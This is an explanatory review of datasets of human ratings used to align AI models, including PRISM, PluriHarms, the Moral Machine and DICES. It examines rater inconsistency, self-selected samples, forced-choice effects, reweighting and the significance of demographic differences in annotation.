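For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, including UK and US samples meant to match the census. They asked each person to hold six conversations with AI models: two on any subject, two about something the person valued and two about something controversial. The participant wrote an opening prompt, saw answers from up to four models and rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without displaying it. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, offering two answers per turn for the participant to rate. The dataset contains 68,371 rated answers.

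*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) collected ratings of prompts instead of answers. One hundred US workers from Prolific each rated the same 150 prompts, imagining that an AI assistant had given a helpful and accurate reply. The scale ran from 0, illustrated by a question about the weather in Seattle, to 100, illustrated by a question about trafficking children. An AI model had written 11 versions of each of 5,692 starting prompts, from benign to plainly harmful. An algorithm then picked the 150 prompts, favoring borderline cases, and 64% came from the middle three of the 11 levels.

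The PluriHarms raters were attentive by the usual standards. Li and colleagues excluded eight of 108 people for failing at least one of three attention checks. On average, the remaining 100 rated three unmistakably harmful prompts at 92 and three harmless ones at 7.

### Counting contradictions

Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. They compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. Two texts matched if their similarity was at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same prompt twice. They called a pair inconsistent if one person's two scores differed by at least 15 points, about one standard deviation of the differences in both datasets.

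By this rule, 136 of 683 candidate pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. Both figures include differences that a careful rater might well intend.

The 673 PluriHarms observations come from only seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of those pairs differ in harm. In one pair, both prompts ask for a description of children tormenting a cat, but the second also asks for the cat's injuries and decline. Such differences are expected, because Li and colleagues had the versions written to differ in harm. According to the appendix's classification, the rater scored the more harmful prompt clearly higher in about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" observations. Excluding these leaves about 134 inconsistent observations, or 20% of the 673.

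In PRISM, the wording of the prompt or the answer differed at least slightly in 71 of the 136 inconsistent pairs. The claim that the median PRISM rater contradicted themselves on 56.4% of similar pairs also conflicts with earlier drafts, which reported that only 27% of raters had any inconsistent pair. If that figure is right, the median rater had none.

The 56.4% figure apparently comes from a wider pool. The appendix lists 43,933 PRISM pairs at the same similarity threshold, of which 54.9% are inconsistent, and 60,557 pairs at the loosest threshold. PRISM's design yields roughly 60,000 pairs in which one person rated two answers to the same prompt, so the wider pool may consist largely of such pairs. Different scores within these pairs are not contradictory, because participants were there to distinguish between the answers.

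### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

Ghafouri and colleagues explain contradictions with two ideas from research on surveys and decisions. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people's answers to policy questions were almost unrelated to their earlier answers. He called these *non-attitudes*, answers that people give despite having no opinion. The second idea is *constructed preferences*, judgments that people form on the spot from whatever stands out at the time. In the disease problem, for example, people's choices change with the wording.

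To apply these ideas, Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the 136 PRISM pairs to 44 in which the prompt, answer and model were all the same, and sorted those into four categories.

| Category | What lies behind the rating | Example of one person's scores | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No opinion | 10, 50 and 100 for a friendly reply to "Hello" | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A judgment that depends on what stands out | 87 and 54 for a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 14 |
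| Measurement artifact | A misreading of the answer or the task | 47 and 1 for an answer that only repeated the prompt | 4 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | A real view that is still forming | 63 and 85 for an answer agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 1 |

Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, ask more carefully when people construct their preferences, and fix the task or screen the raters when ratings reflect confusion. Of these categories, only genuine preferences would go into training as they are.

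Non-attitudes make up 57% of the 44 cases, but the researchers selected only cases where the scores were at least 15 points apart. They left out people who gave similar scores to an identical answer, so the percentages don't measure how common non-attitudes are among all PRISM ratings.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that content type strongly predicted a case's category. For example, all 18 cases involving greetings and other generic exchanges were non-attitudes. But one sorting criterion was whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about such content, so this pattern follows largely from how the cases were sorted. Only four of the 44 cases involved ethical or political values, and none of them was a non-attitude. Erratic ratings of greetings are therefore weak grounds for doubting people's moral judgments.

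It is also unclear how many of these ratings came from separate occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues say they did, but the filtering steps they list only match the rater, prompt, answer and model, and don't check when the person gave each score. After the opening turn in PRISM, both answers came from the same model, which could produce the same short reply twice in one turn.

Someone who sees two identical answers side by side still has to choose one, and may raise its score to mark the choice. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that PRISM participants gave the answers they chose an average score of 81.7 and the others 54.1. Part of that gap reflects real differences in quality, which identical answers can't have. Some identical answers could therefore get different scores because the interface requires a choice, even if the participant's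 opinion hasn't changed.

### Three pairs of equivalent harm prompts

The PluriHarms evidence is closer to moral judgment. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three of the seven prompt pairs to be equivalent requests in different words. In 16.7% of the observations on these pairs, a rater's two scores were more than 30 points apart.

| Subject of the two prompts | Average harm ratings | Raters whose scores were more than 30 points apart |
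|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Reverse-engineering an app to find security flaws | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Manipulating a nuclear reactor's boron controls | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

In the most extreme case, a rater gave one reactor prompt 100 and the other 0. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute such gaps to constructed preferences and say that technical wording changed how dangerous the request seemed.

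The 15-point gap between the average ratings of the reactor prompts shows that the wording shifted the group as a whole, since random contradictions would mostly cancel out. But the raters may have seen a real difference between the prompts. One was about ignoring alarms while rapidly increasing reactivity, and the other about maximising power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent.

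The app prompts provide better evidence of individual inconsistency, because their average scores are almost equal even though more than a fifth of raters scored the two prompts very differently. But one prompt specifies that nobody will exploit the flaws and the other asks for detailed steps, and raters may reasonably disagree about which of these details matters more.

PluriHarms also lacks a baseline, since it has no exact repeats to show how far a person's ratings would have moved if the wording had stayed the same. In the kidney studies, people often reversed close decisions even when the choice was identical, so some of the 16.7% may be unrelated to wording. A supplementary survey by Ghafouri and colleagues doesn't settle this. It had 15 participants and two pairs of harm prompts, and about 13% of participants changed their score by at least 15 points.

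### Are less consistent raters more lenient?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that raters' contradictions are not random, because less consistent raters judged the PluriHarms prompts less harmful. Random contradictions would add noise to a reward model's scores without biasing them in either direction.

For this analysis they measured inconsistency differently. Three AI models sorted the prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm, and the researchers kept the labels on which all three agreed. For each rater and theme with at least five prompts, they calculated

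inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / average variance of random sets of the person's ratings.

The random sets contain the same number of prompts as the theme. A ratio near 1 means that a person's ratings of, say, privacy prompts vary as much as ratings picked at random from everything they judged. Raters with higher average ratios tended to give lower harm ratings (*r* = −0.65). The less consistent half of raters gave ratings 13.19 points lower on average than the other half.

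Someone who rates everything near 100 would look consistent under the 15-point rule, because their scores would never be far apart. The ratio avoids this problem by comparing each rater only with themselves. If a rater scattered scores at random between 90 and 100, both variances would be small and the ratio would be about 1.

The ratio still doesn't account for real differences in harm between prompts on the same theme. Suppose five prompts about child safety range from mild to severe. One rater scores them 40, 55, 70, 85 and 100, which gives a variance of about 560. Another scores all five 100, which gives a variance of zero. If random sets of each person's ratings have an average variance of 600, the first rater's ratio is 0.94 and the second's is 0. The rater who distinguished mild prompts from severe ones therefore looks almost random, while the one who gave them all the same score looks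 perfectly consistent. The second rater also has the higher average, so a group containing both kinds of people would show the reported correlation even if nobody contradicted themselves.

The correlation may therefore arise because some people judge prompts by topic and others by detail. A cleaner test would measure how inconsistently people rate exact repeats and compare that with their ratings of other prompts.

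### How many verdicts change

The 13.19 points are the gap between the more consistent and less consistent halves of the raters. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much, or 6.6 points.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, where a rating above 50 counts as "harmful". But in the appendix, using only the more consistent half of the raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11 (7.3%). The 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two, 28 of 150. If no prompt was counted twice, that is how often the two halves disagreed with each other.

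Some verdicts would change no matter which raters were removed. If 55 of 100 raters consider a prompt harmful, a random half of the 100 will have a majority for "not harmful" about 12% of the time. If 52 consider it harmful, the chance is about 27%. PluriHarms has unusually many such prompts because Li and colleagues selected for borderline cases. Ghafouri and colleagues drew repeated panels of five from all raters and from each half, but not from a random half, so the number of reversals due to chance is unknown.

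A 13-point gap between two groups of about 50 people is much larger than random division would normally produce, so chance probably isn't the whole explanation. But dividing the raters into strict and lenient halves would also change borderline verdicts, even if both halves were equally consistent. The reversals therefore show that verdicts can depend on which raters a developer keeps, but they don't show that the more consistent raters are right.

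### Inattention and other explanations

Ghafouri and colleagues consider whether the contradictions come from people who weren't paying attention. They answer that the contradictions persist among people who passed the attention checks and rated the unambiguous prompts sensibly, and vary with wording and content.

The three equivalent pairs support them on this point. If inattentive raters set the slider at random, they would have to account for about 4% of ratings to give 5% of raters a large gap on the Goldman Sachs prompts. The same rate would produce large gaps for only 3–4% of raters on each of the other two pairs, where the actual figures were 22% and 24%. Skimming is harder to rule out, because a rater who skims can still see that a question about a banker's degree is harmless but may miss the part of a technical prompt that makes it dangerous.

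In a statistical model of 97 PluriHarms raters, none of 14 traits, including age, education, politics and psychological measures, clearly predicted the inconsistency ratio, though a sample of this size could have missed small effects. The theme of the prompts accounted for more than four times as much variation in the ratio as differences between raters did, so screening out particular raters would leave most of that variation in place.

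Other results from the two datasets bear on whether people have stable individual preferences. Li and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 100 of a person's harm ratings and had it predict the other 50. Its predictions missed by an average of 19.6 points, compared with 25.4 when it received the group's average ratings instead. If people's ratings were mostly non-attitudes, their earlier ratings wouldn't help this much, though part of the gain may come from learning whether a person tends to use high or low numbers.

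The result from PRISM is less encouraging. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model with one part shared by everyone and another specific to each person. The personal part didn't reliably improve predictions. When they added an artificial preference to the data, the method found it, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. But the median participant supplied only 15 comparisons for the test, so the method may have missed weaker personal preferences.

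People can also have a real preference that is too weak for them to make the same choice consistently. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants repeated their choices less reliably when they had first called one response only "slightly better", so the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" comparisons.

### Can better noise models solve the problem?

The strongest objection that Ghafouri and colleagues discuss is that the field already has suitable statistical tools. A reward model can include separate parameters for each annotator and each item to account for erratic raters and hard-to-judge prompts. The researchers reply that a single noise model would blur the distinction between a rating that contains no information about someone's values and one that depends on the wording, and that such models are poorly suited to errors that lean towards leniency.

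The second part of the reply is weak. A model can include a leniency parameter for each annotator as easily as a reliability parameter, and training methods that weight raters by reliability already exist. The first part is stronger. One rating per person and item can't show whether the person would give the same rating again, so better noise models would still need repeated questions, which few datasets contain.

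Some developers would object that repeating questions costs too much. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that a basic check would add 5–10% to the cost of annotation. They accept others' view that human ratings may matter less as models learn from AI feedback and from tasks with checkable answers, but point out that these ratings remain central to safety training and evaluation. AI judges have the same problem if developers validate them against unstable human ratings.

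The last objection is that current methods may work well enough despite the contradictions. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that this is an open question, because they didn't retrain a reward model to measure the effect. A direct test would train one model on all the ratings, another without the least consistent raters, and a third without an equal number of raters chosen at random. It would then compare how well the models predict judgments that people gave consistently.

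## The Moral Machine and its self-selected volunteers

The raters in PRISM and PluriHarms were paid through a platform where many people regularly answer surveys. The Moral Machine, a website about self-driving cars, collected moral judgments from unpaid visitors, so it shows what demographic skew looks like without payment or professional participants. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports that about 2.3 million people from 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million decisions on the site between June 2016 and December 2017.

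### Thirteen dilemmas and three clusters of countries

In each dilemma, a self-driving car's brakes had failed and it would kill one of two groups of characters. The user clicked on the outcome they preferred. A session had 13 dilemmas: one random, and two each about age, gender, fitness, social status, species (people or pets) and the number of characters. The website also varied whether the car had to swerve, whether one group was inside it, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. Afterwards, users saw a summary of their choices, which they could share with friends online.

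Awad and colleagues measured each preference as an *average marginal component effect* (AMCE), the difference between two probabilities. For age, it is

AMCE = P(spare the young) − P(spare the elderly) = 0.49.

When users had to choose between sparing young and elderly characters, they spared the young about 74.5% of the time. They also strongly favored people over pets and larger groups over smaller ones. They moderately preferred law-abiding pedestrians and high-status characters. They had weaker preferences for fit people, for women, for pedestrians over passengers, and for the car staying on course.

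The researchers then grouped 130 countries by how similar their nine preferences were and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists mainly of Latin America, France and places with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was weakest in the Eastern cluster and strongest in the Southern cluster, where users also showed a stronger preference for sparing women and fit people.

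Repeat sessions by the same users seem to have had little effect on the site's results. When Awad and colleagues kept only each user's first completed session, every preference kept the same direction and rank. Careless clicking is harder to rule out, since their main analysis excluded only responses that took more than 30 minutes. But if a fifth of the decisions were random, the average marginal component effect (AMCE) for age among the rest would be higher than in the full data, at 0.61.

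### Who the volunteers were

After a session, users could fill in a survey about themselves, and between a fifth and a quarter did, depending on which responses researchers count. *Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (Kim, Kwon et al., 2025) describes 463,675 of these people, most of them under 30 and more of them men than women. Its "younger" group, based on the sample's own age distribution, was 18 to 21, and its "older" group started at 32. Awad and colleagues counted 586,000 users with demographic details, 27% of them women. Most users had been to college.

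The volunteers probably also differed from the public in ways the survey didn't measure. Awad and colleagues suggest that they resemble the internet-connected, tech-savvy people who are interested in driverless cars and likely to adopt them early. That could be the right group for a carmaker studying its first customers, but it may not represent the pedestrians in the dilemmas, who could be anyone.

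The worldwide averages are also skewed because they pool decisions from every country. One country supplied 448,125 respondents, while others in the cluster analysis supplied barely 100. Each country's weight in the averages therefore depends on how many of its people visited the website, regardless of its population.

### Why millions of answers don't remove the bias

In the earlier example of two equally large groups, 55% of the public judge an act wrong, but only 46% do in a pool with too few members of the first group. With 100 answers from that pool, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, wide enough to include 55%. With a million answers, the margin shrinks to 0.1 points but the estimate is still centered on 46%, so the wrong figure looks more certain.

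Meng (2018), in *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)*, calls this the "Big Data Paradox". His formula for the error in a sample's average is

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ.

*f* is the share of the population that answers, and σ is the spread of opinion, which is 0.5 when people split evenly on a yes-or-no question. ρ is the correlation between answering the survey and holding the view. It is zero on average in a random sample, but usually not when people choose whether to take part.

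If 1% of a population answers and ρ is 0.005, the error is 0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5, or about 2.5 percentage points, which is also the typical error of a random sample of 400 people. Meng applied this reasoning to survey data from the 2016 US presidential election and concluded that a self-reported sample of roughly two million could be no more accurate than a random sample of about 400.

### What reweighting can and can't repair

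*Post-stratification* reweights the answers so that each group counts in proportion to its share of the target population:

adjusted share = sum over groups of (group's share of the population × share of its respondents who give the answer).

Suppose 1,000 people answer, 200 from the first group and 800 from the second. In the first group 140 people (70%) judge the act wrong, and in the second 320 (40%) do, for an unadjusted total of 46%. Since each group makes up half the population, the adjusted share is

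0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 40% = 55%.

The correction reduces precision because it counts each answer from the first group four times as much as one from the second. The 1,000 answers are about as informative as 640 from a balanced sample.

Reweighting also assumes that the people who answered resemble the rest of their group. Suppose the sample is a tiny part of the population, and the figure for members of the first group outside it is 80% instead of 70%. The true overall figure is then 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = 60%, but reweighting still gives 55%. The data don't show this error, because the people whose answers would reveal it didn't answer.

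Surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in India show how large the remaining error can be. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys with official records. The larger one typically had 25,000 respondents and used weights, yet its estimates were too high by an average of 37%. The smaller one, a designed survey with about 2,700 respondents, had an average error of 14%.

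Awad and colleagues reweighted the Americans who had taken the demographic survey to match US census data on gender, age, income and education. The direction and order of the preferences stayed the same, except for the weak preference for pedestrians over passengers. This is evidence that the sample's best-known skews, towards men and young people, didn't produce the main results in the United States.

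But the adjustment could hardly have changed much. In the worldwide data, Awad and colleagues found that no personal characteristic they measured had an effect as large as 0.1 on any preference. If women and men differed by 0.1, raising women's share from 27% to 50% would move the average by only 0.023. The traits that researchers could adjust for were weak predictors of the answers and did not include interest in self-driving cars, which might be a better predictor.

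Even a modest adjustment would matter for a training signal. An adjustment that lowered the AMCE for age from 0.49 to 0.42 would shrink the reward gap from 1.07 to 0.90.

Awad and colleagues also cite the differences between countries as evidence that the data are sound. The more culturally distant a country is from the United States, the more its Moral Machine preferences tend to differ from American ones (correlation 0.49). Pure noise wouldn't produce this pattern, but a shared bias could leave it intact. If volunteers everywhere were more willing than their compatriots to sacrifice the elderly, and by the same amount, the comparisons between countries would still be accurate even though every country's average was wrong.

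### Do forced choices create preferences?

A representative sample would still have had to choose between the Moral Machine's two options. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that the Moral Machine found preferences for unequal treatment because it gave people no way to ask for equal treatment. They put simpler questions to 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, from samples designed to resemble the public. In one comparison, some participants had to choose between a car that kills men to save women and one that does the reverse, while others could also choose to treat both groups equally. Of those who had to choose, 87.7% saved women, but 97.9% of those who could choose equal treatment did so.

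In a second study, Bigman and Gray changed the third option to mention killing explicitly. It now said that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Most people still chose it for gender, fitness and status, but 53.1% preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. In a third study, 89.9% preferred a car that ignored all personal features to one that used them.

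Awad and colleagues replied that the first study's wording had favored equality, because only the other two options contained the word "kill". They noted that the second study's wording reduced support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions. They also had unpublished answers from 585,531 Moral Machine users who had set a slider for each preference, with equal treatment at the midpoint.

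The table compares the three methods. The first column of figures shows the share of users who spared the first group, converted from published AMCEs. In the next column, the figure for age comes from Bigman and Gray's first study and the others from their second.

| Dilemma | Spared the first group on the Moral Machine | Preferred equal treatment when offered it | Most common slider answer |
|---|---|---|---|
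| Young or elderly | 75% | About 80% | Favor the young |
| High or low status | 65% | 84.7% | Equal treatment |
| Fit or large | 60% | 88.8% | Equal treatment |
| Women or men | 55% | 92.6% | Equal treatment |

Awad and colleagues accept that, on status, what users chose in the dilemmas differed from what they said they wanted. They regard the sliders as confirming the other results, since the strong preferences stayed strong and the weak ones centered on equality. The evidence on age is less clear than that suggests. Each slider started near the user's estimated preference, which may have influenced the answer. When the researchers counted only sliders people had moved, they excluded anyone who was content with a starting point at or near equality.

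Awad and colleagues also argue that users who objected to judging by age could have ignored it, and that if millions had done so, the preference would have disappeared. But it would have disappeared only if nearly everyone had ignored age. If 49% of users always spared the young and the other 51% ignored age completely, the AMCE would still be 0.49. The same figure could come from a public in which everybody leans moderately towards the young.

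The gender results show that a forced choice can exaggerate a preference. On the Moral Machine, where several features varied at once, users spared women about 55% of the time. When Bigman and Gray asked about gender alone, participants spared women 87.7% of the time. Many people may use gender to break a tie but otherwise give it little weight. The Bradley–Terry rule would convert these percentages into reward gaps of 0.20 and 1.96, even though nearly everyone preferred to treat men and women equally when given that option. Annotators who compare two chatbot responses can face the same problem if they would rather reject both.

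### A yardstick for language models

Researchers now use the volunteers' averages to judge AI models. Bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2025), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, gave similar dilemmas to 52 models and calculated nine AMCEs for each. They then measured the model's distance from the human averages:

D = √(sum of the nine squared differences between model and human AMCEs).

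The main result was that larger models tended to be closer to the human averages. Among models with published sizes, the correlation between size and distance from those averages was −0.54. Newer versions weren't consistently closer than older ones, and many models exaggerated human preferences. GPT-4, for example, had an AMCE above 0.9 for sparing people over pets, compared with about 0.6 for the volunteers. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) extended the comparison to 75 model configurations and found that a tenfold increase in size reduced the distance by about 21%.

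Some of the measured distance may come from the test itself. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that the scenarios in an earlier study by Takemoto were unbalanced. A model that always answered "Case 1" would have spared the elderly in three-quarters of the age dilemmas, and so appeared to prefer them. They also found that Llama 3.1 70B gave the same answer across 16 trivial variations of the prompt only about 13% of the time. Bin Ahmad and Takemoto generated their scenarios with the earlier study's method, so the same imbalance may affect their results.

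The skew of the sample affects the human benchmark that models are compared with. Takemoto calls this benchmark "human preferences", but it describes people who visited one website in 2016 and 2017. If the public cares less about age than those visitors did, a model that matches the public will get a worse score than one that matches the visitors. Bin Ahmad and Takemoto acknowledge that a worldwide average hides cultural differences and that binary choices simplify moral decisions. Kim and colleagues compared models with separate demographic groups, which avoids some of the averaging, but the members of each group were still volunteers.

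Scoring models by their distance from the volunteers' answers also penalises equal treatment. In 2017, a German government commission said that self-driving cars must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age. If a model followed that rule for age, status, fitness and gender, and matched the volunteers exactly on everything else, its distance would be √(0.49² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1²), or about 0.6, the same as the closest GPT-4 version in the 2025 study.

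## Fairness and harm ratings compared across groups of annotators

The Moral Machine's participants were volunteers, so their skew is a poor guide to how far paid crowdworkers differ from the public. In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) tested this difference more directly by giving the same questions to three groups in the United States. The groups were a sample of 743 people that Qualtrics matched to the census by gender, age, race, region and income; 755 crowdworkers from Clickworker; and 175 people who work on AI.

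Participants first chose the five most important of 12 values for AI systems. Crowdworkers and the public both put safety, privacy and performance at the top, though crowdworkers chose accountability less often than the public did. Participants then rated the importance of seven values in particular settings, such as a bank using AI to judge loan applications. The table shows how much the other two groups' ratings differed from the public's, after the researchers controlled for gender, race, age, education, politics and some relevant experience. The scale appears to run from 0 to 1, so one step on the five-point question would be 0.25.

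| Value | Crowdworkers | AI practitioners |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| Accountability | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| Autonomy | −0.04 | 0.01 |
| Transparency | −0.03 | −0.09 |
| Safety | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| Privacy | 0.01 | −0.08 |
| Performance | 0.00 | −0.05 |

These gaps are small: the largest for crowdworkers is about a quarter of a step, and changing the setting from bank loans to film recommendations lowered the importance of fairness three times as much. Jakesch and colleagues conclude that crowdworkers have similar priorities to the public. The rankings support this, but on fairness the crowdworkers were as far from the public as the AI practitioners were. That gap remains after the controls, so post-stratification on the same traits wouldn't remove it.

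In the last task, participants decided which of two conflicting values developers should prioritize. The crowdworkers differed clearly from the public on only one of five conflicts, fairness against performance. The article's text and its regression table give opposite directions for this difference. The table is probably right, because its other rows match the text only if a positive number means favoring performance, which would mean crowdworkers favored performance more than the public did. The difference was about a fifth of the typical spread in individual answers.

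The researchers dropped everyone who failed more than one attention check, which removed 31% of the census-matched sample and 20% of the crowdworkers. The remaining public sample may therefore match the census less closely. The survey also asked about values in the abstract, and people who agree that fairness matters can still disagree about what is fair.

### Fairness judgments by age, education and politics

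For *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,000 workers from Mechanical Turk and Prolific to judge 20 pairs of comments each. The comments were often toxic, and those in each pair were nearly identical but mentioned different groups, such as two religions. Workers decided whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete one comment and keep the other, and predicted how the average American would answer.

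The table converts the researchers' odds ratios into percentage points, assuming that the comparison group splits evenly, which is where a given odds ratio makes the largest difference in percentage points. A negative number means that fewer people than in the comparison group accepted treating the two comments differently.

| Group | Compared with | Own opinion | Prediction for the average American |
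|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 38 or over | Under 38 | −4 | +6 |
| High school education | Bachelor's degree | −6 | −8 |
| No high school education | Bachelor's degree | −14 | −18 |
| Independents | Democrats | −5 | −10 |
| Republicans | Democrats | +2 | +3 |
| White | Non-White | −2 | −2 |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | −2 | +6 |

Chance could explain the differences in personal opinion by race, by LGBTQ+ identity and between Republicans and Democrats. Men and women hardly differed on either question. (The article's discussion describes the age results the other way round, but its table gives the directions shown here.)

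In a Bradley–Terry model, an odds ratio changes the reward gap by its natural logarithm, whatever the starting share. The odds ratio for a high school education is 0.79, so replacing annotators who have degrees with annotators who stopped at high school would move the gap by 0.24, which is enough to reverse a close verdict but not a clear one. Lerner and colleagues chose the 1,500 pairs on which earlier annotators had disagreed most, so the gaps may differ on ordinary items.

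Older workers were less willing than younger ones to accept unequal treatment themselves, but more likely to think that the average American would accept it. Developers who ask annotators what most people think, hoping to correct for a skewed pool, may therefore replace one skew with another.

The researchers then trained classifiers on each group's labels using BERT, an early Google language model. They used only the predictions about the average American, because most of the older training data lacked personal opinions. The model trained on a group's own labels often did not predict that group best, as it should have if groups had distinct and learnable views. On labels from workers aged 38 or over, the model trained on younger workers' labels scored 62.9%, while the one trained on the older workers' own labels scored 59.1%, where guessing would score 50%. The models differed from each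 other by more than chance, so the source of the labels mattered, but the researchers could not easily interpret how.

For eight of nine broad groups, an equal-weight vote among models trained on different groups was more accurate than one model trained on everyone. Accuracy was 68.4% against 63.0% for White workers and 60.5% against 56.5% for non-White workers. Some of the gain may come from combining several models, which often helps even when they all learn from the same kind of people.

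### How much of the variation belongs to groups

Datasets in which many people rate the same items let researchers separate differences between groups from differences between individuals. One such dataset is DICES, a collection of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. *DICES Dataset* (2023) reports more than 2.5 million ratings, but they come from only about 250 people and 1,340 conversations. Between 60 and 104 raters from the United States and India judged each conversation.

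*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) fitted a series of statistical models to these ratings. A model that used only the identities of the rater and the conversation accounted for 58.8% of the variation. Adding race, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection raised this to 60.4%. The increase understates the role of demographics, because the first model's estimate of each rater's personal tendency already includes any tendency they share with their demographic group.

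The added traits and the collection phase accounted for 28.1% of the variation by themselves. But phase had the largest effects, and the last phase included more harmful conversations by design, so the share for demographics must be smaller, though the published figures don't isolate it. About 40% of the variation remained unexplained even when the model included the rater, the conversation and the demographics. This remainder includes individual raters' reactions to particular conversations and the kind of inconsistency that the kidney studies measured.

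For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,309 people from 21 countries in eight regions to rate the offensiveness of about 4,500 English comments, and excluded anyone who failed one or more of five control questions. They compared agreement within each region with agreement between that region and everyone else, but did not report shares of variance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.14 within regions and from 0.09 to 0.11 with outsiders. Two people from the same region therefore agreed only slightly more than two people from different regions. The researchers favored contentious comments, which lowers all of these figures.

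They also grouped people by their answers to a questionnaire about moral values. One of the six groups, whose members cared little about purity, was more cohesive than any region (agreement was 0.18 within the group and 0.12 with outsiders). In three others, members agreed with each other no more than with outsiders, so similar values don't reliably lead to similar judgments either.

*How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier study of toxicity ratings from 50 countries, in which scores varied significantly between countries but more between individuals.

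### Why a group difference can lose its significance

Some studies overstate how certain a group difference is by treating one person's many ratings as if they came from different people. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) describes POPQUORN, in which 262 people gave 13,036 ratings of the offensiveness of 1,500 Reddit comments on a five-point scale. The original analysis found significant differences by race, age and gender identity.

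Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, repeated the analysis and then allowed each annotator a personal baseline. The estimated gap between Black annotators and the comparison group barely changed, from 0.183 to 0.187 points. But its standard error grew from 0.045 to 0.160, and the probability of seeing a gap this large by chance rose from 0.004% to 24%. Every other significant demographic difference also lost significance.

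Each person gave about 50 ratings, and a strict person is strict in all of them. Accounting for this makes the standard error 3.6 times larger, so the 13,036 ratings carry about as much information on group differences as 1,000 independent ones would. A sample of 262 people is too small to tell whether the groups agree.

*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) reports a similar result for labels of sexism in tweets. Gender was no longer significant once the model accounted for differences between annotators and between tweets, and the tweets were the main source of variation. *Whose Preferences?* may overstate the significance of its results for the same reason. It followed the method of earlier studies, at least two of which, according to Maurer and colleagues, did not account for differences between individual annotators.

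### A clear gap that predicts little

A real difference between groups may still be of little use for predicting one person's answer. Suppose two equal groups judge an act, and 55% of the first and 45% of the second call it wrong. With 1,000 people in each group, chance would almost never produce a gap this large. But someone who guesses each person's answer from their group will be right only 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

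When the groups are the same size and opinion overall is evenly split, the share of the variation that group membership explains is simply the square of the gap:

share explained = gap² = 0.10² = 1%.

When two groups' ratings differ by 20 points, group membership explains 4% of the variance in judgments, and when they differ by 30 points, it explains 9%. In the running example, where 70% of one group and 40% of the other judge an act wrong, predicting each person's judgment from their group's majority view is correct 65% of the time, compared with 55% for predicting that everyone will judge the act wrong.

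Inferring an individual's view from the group's average is known as the ecological fallacy. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether such inferences could improve a model that predicts individual annotators' labels of toxic content. They added layers for annotators' sociodemographic groups and found no significant improvement. Lerner and colleagues cite an experiment by Eve Fleisig and co-authors in which demographic information helped a great deal, so the benefit seems to depend on the data and on what other information the model receives.

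A skewed pool can still bias the ratings. In the first example, group membership explains only 1% of the variation, but a pool drawn entirely from the second group would record 45% instead of 50%, and buying more labels from that group would not correct the error.

### Which questions divide groups

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, found almost no differences between groups of raters. They wrote 2,262 everyday dilemmas, such as whether a manager who fears layoffs should admit it to an anxious team, and collected ten answers to each from a pool of 550 raters. Support for the more empathetic action was 42% among raters from England, the United States and elsewhere, 41% among women and 43% among men. The largest difference was by age, with 47% support among people under 35 and 41% among those aged 45 to 54. On assertiveness,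 impulsiveness and controlling one's emotions, sizable groups were within about five points of each other.

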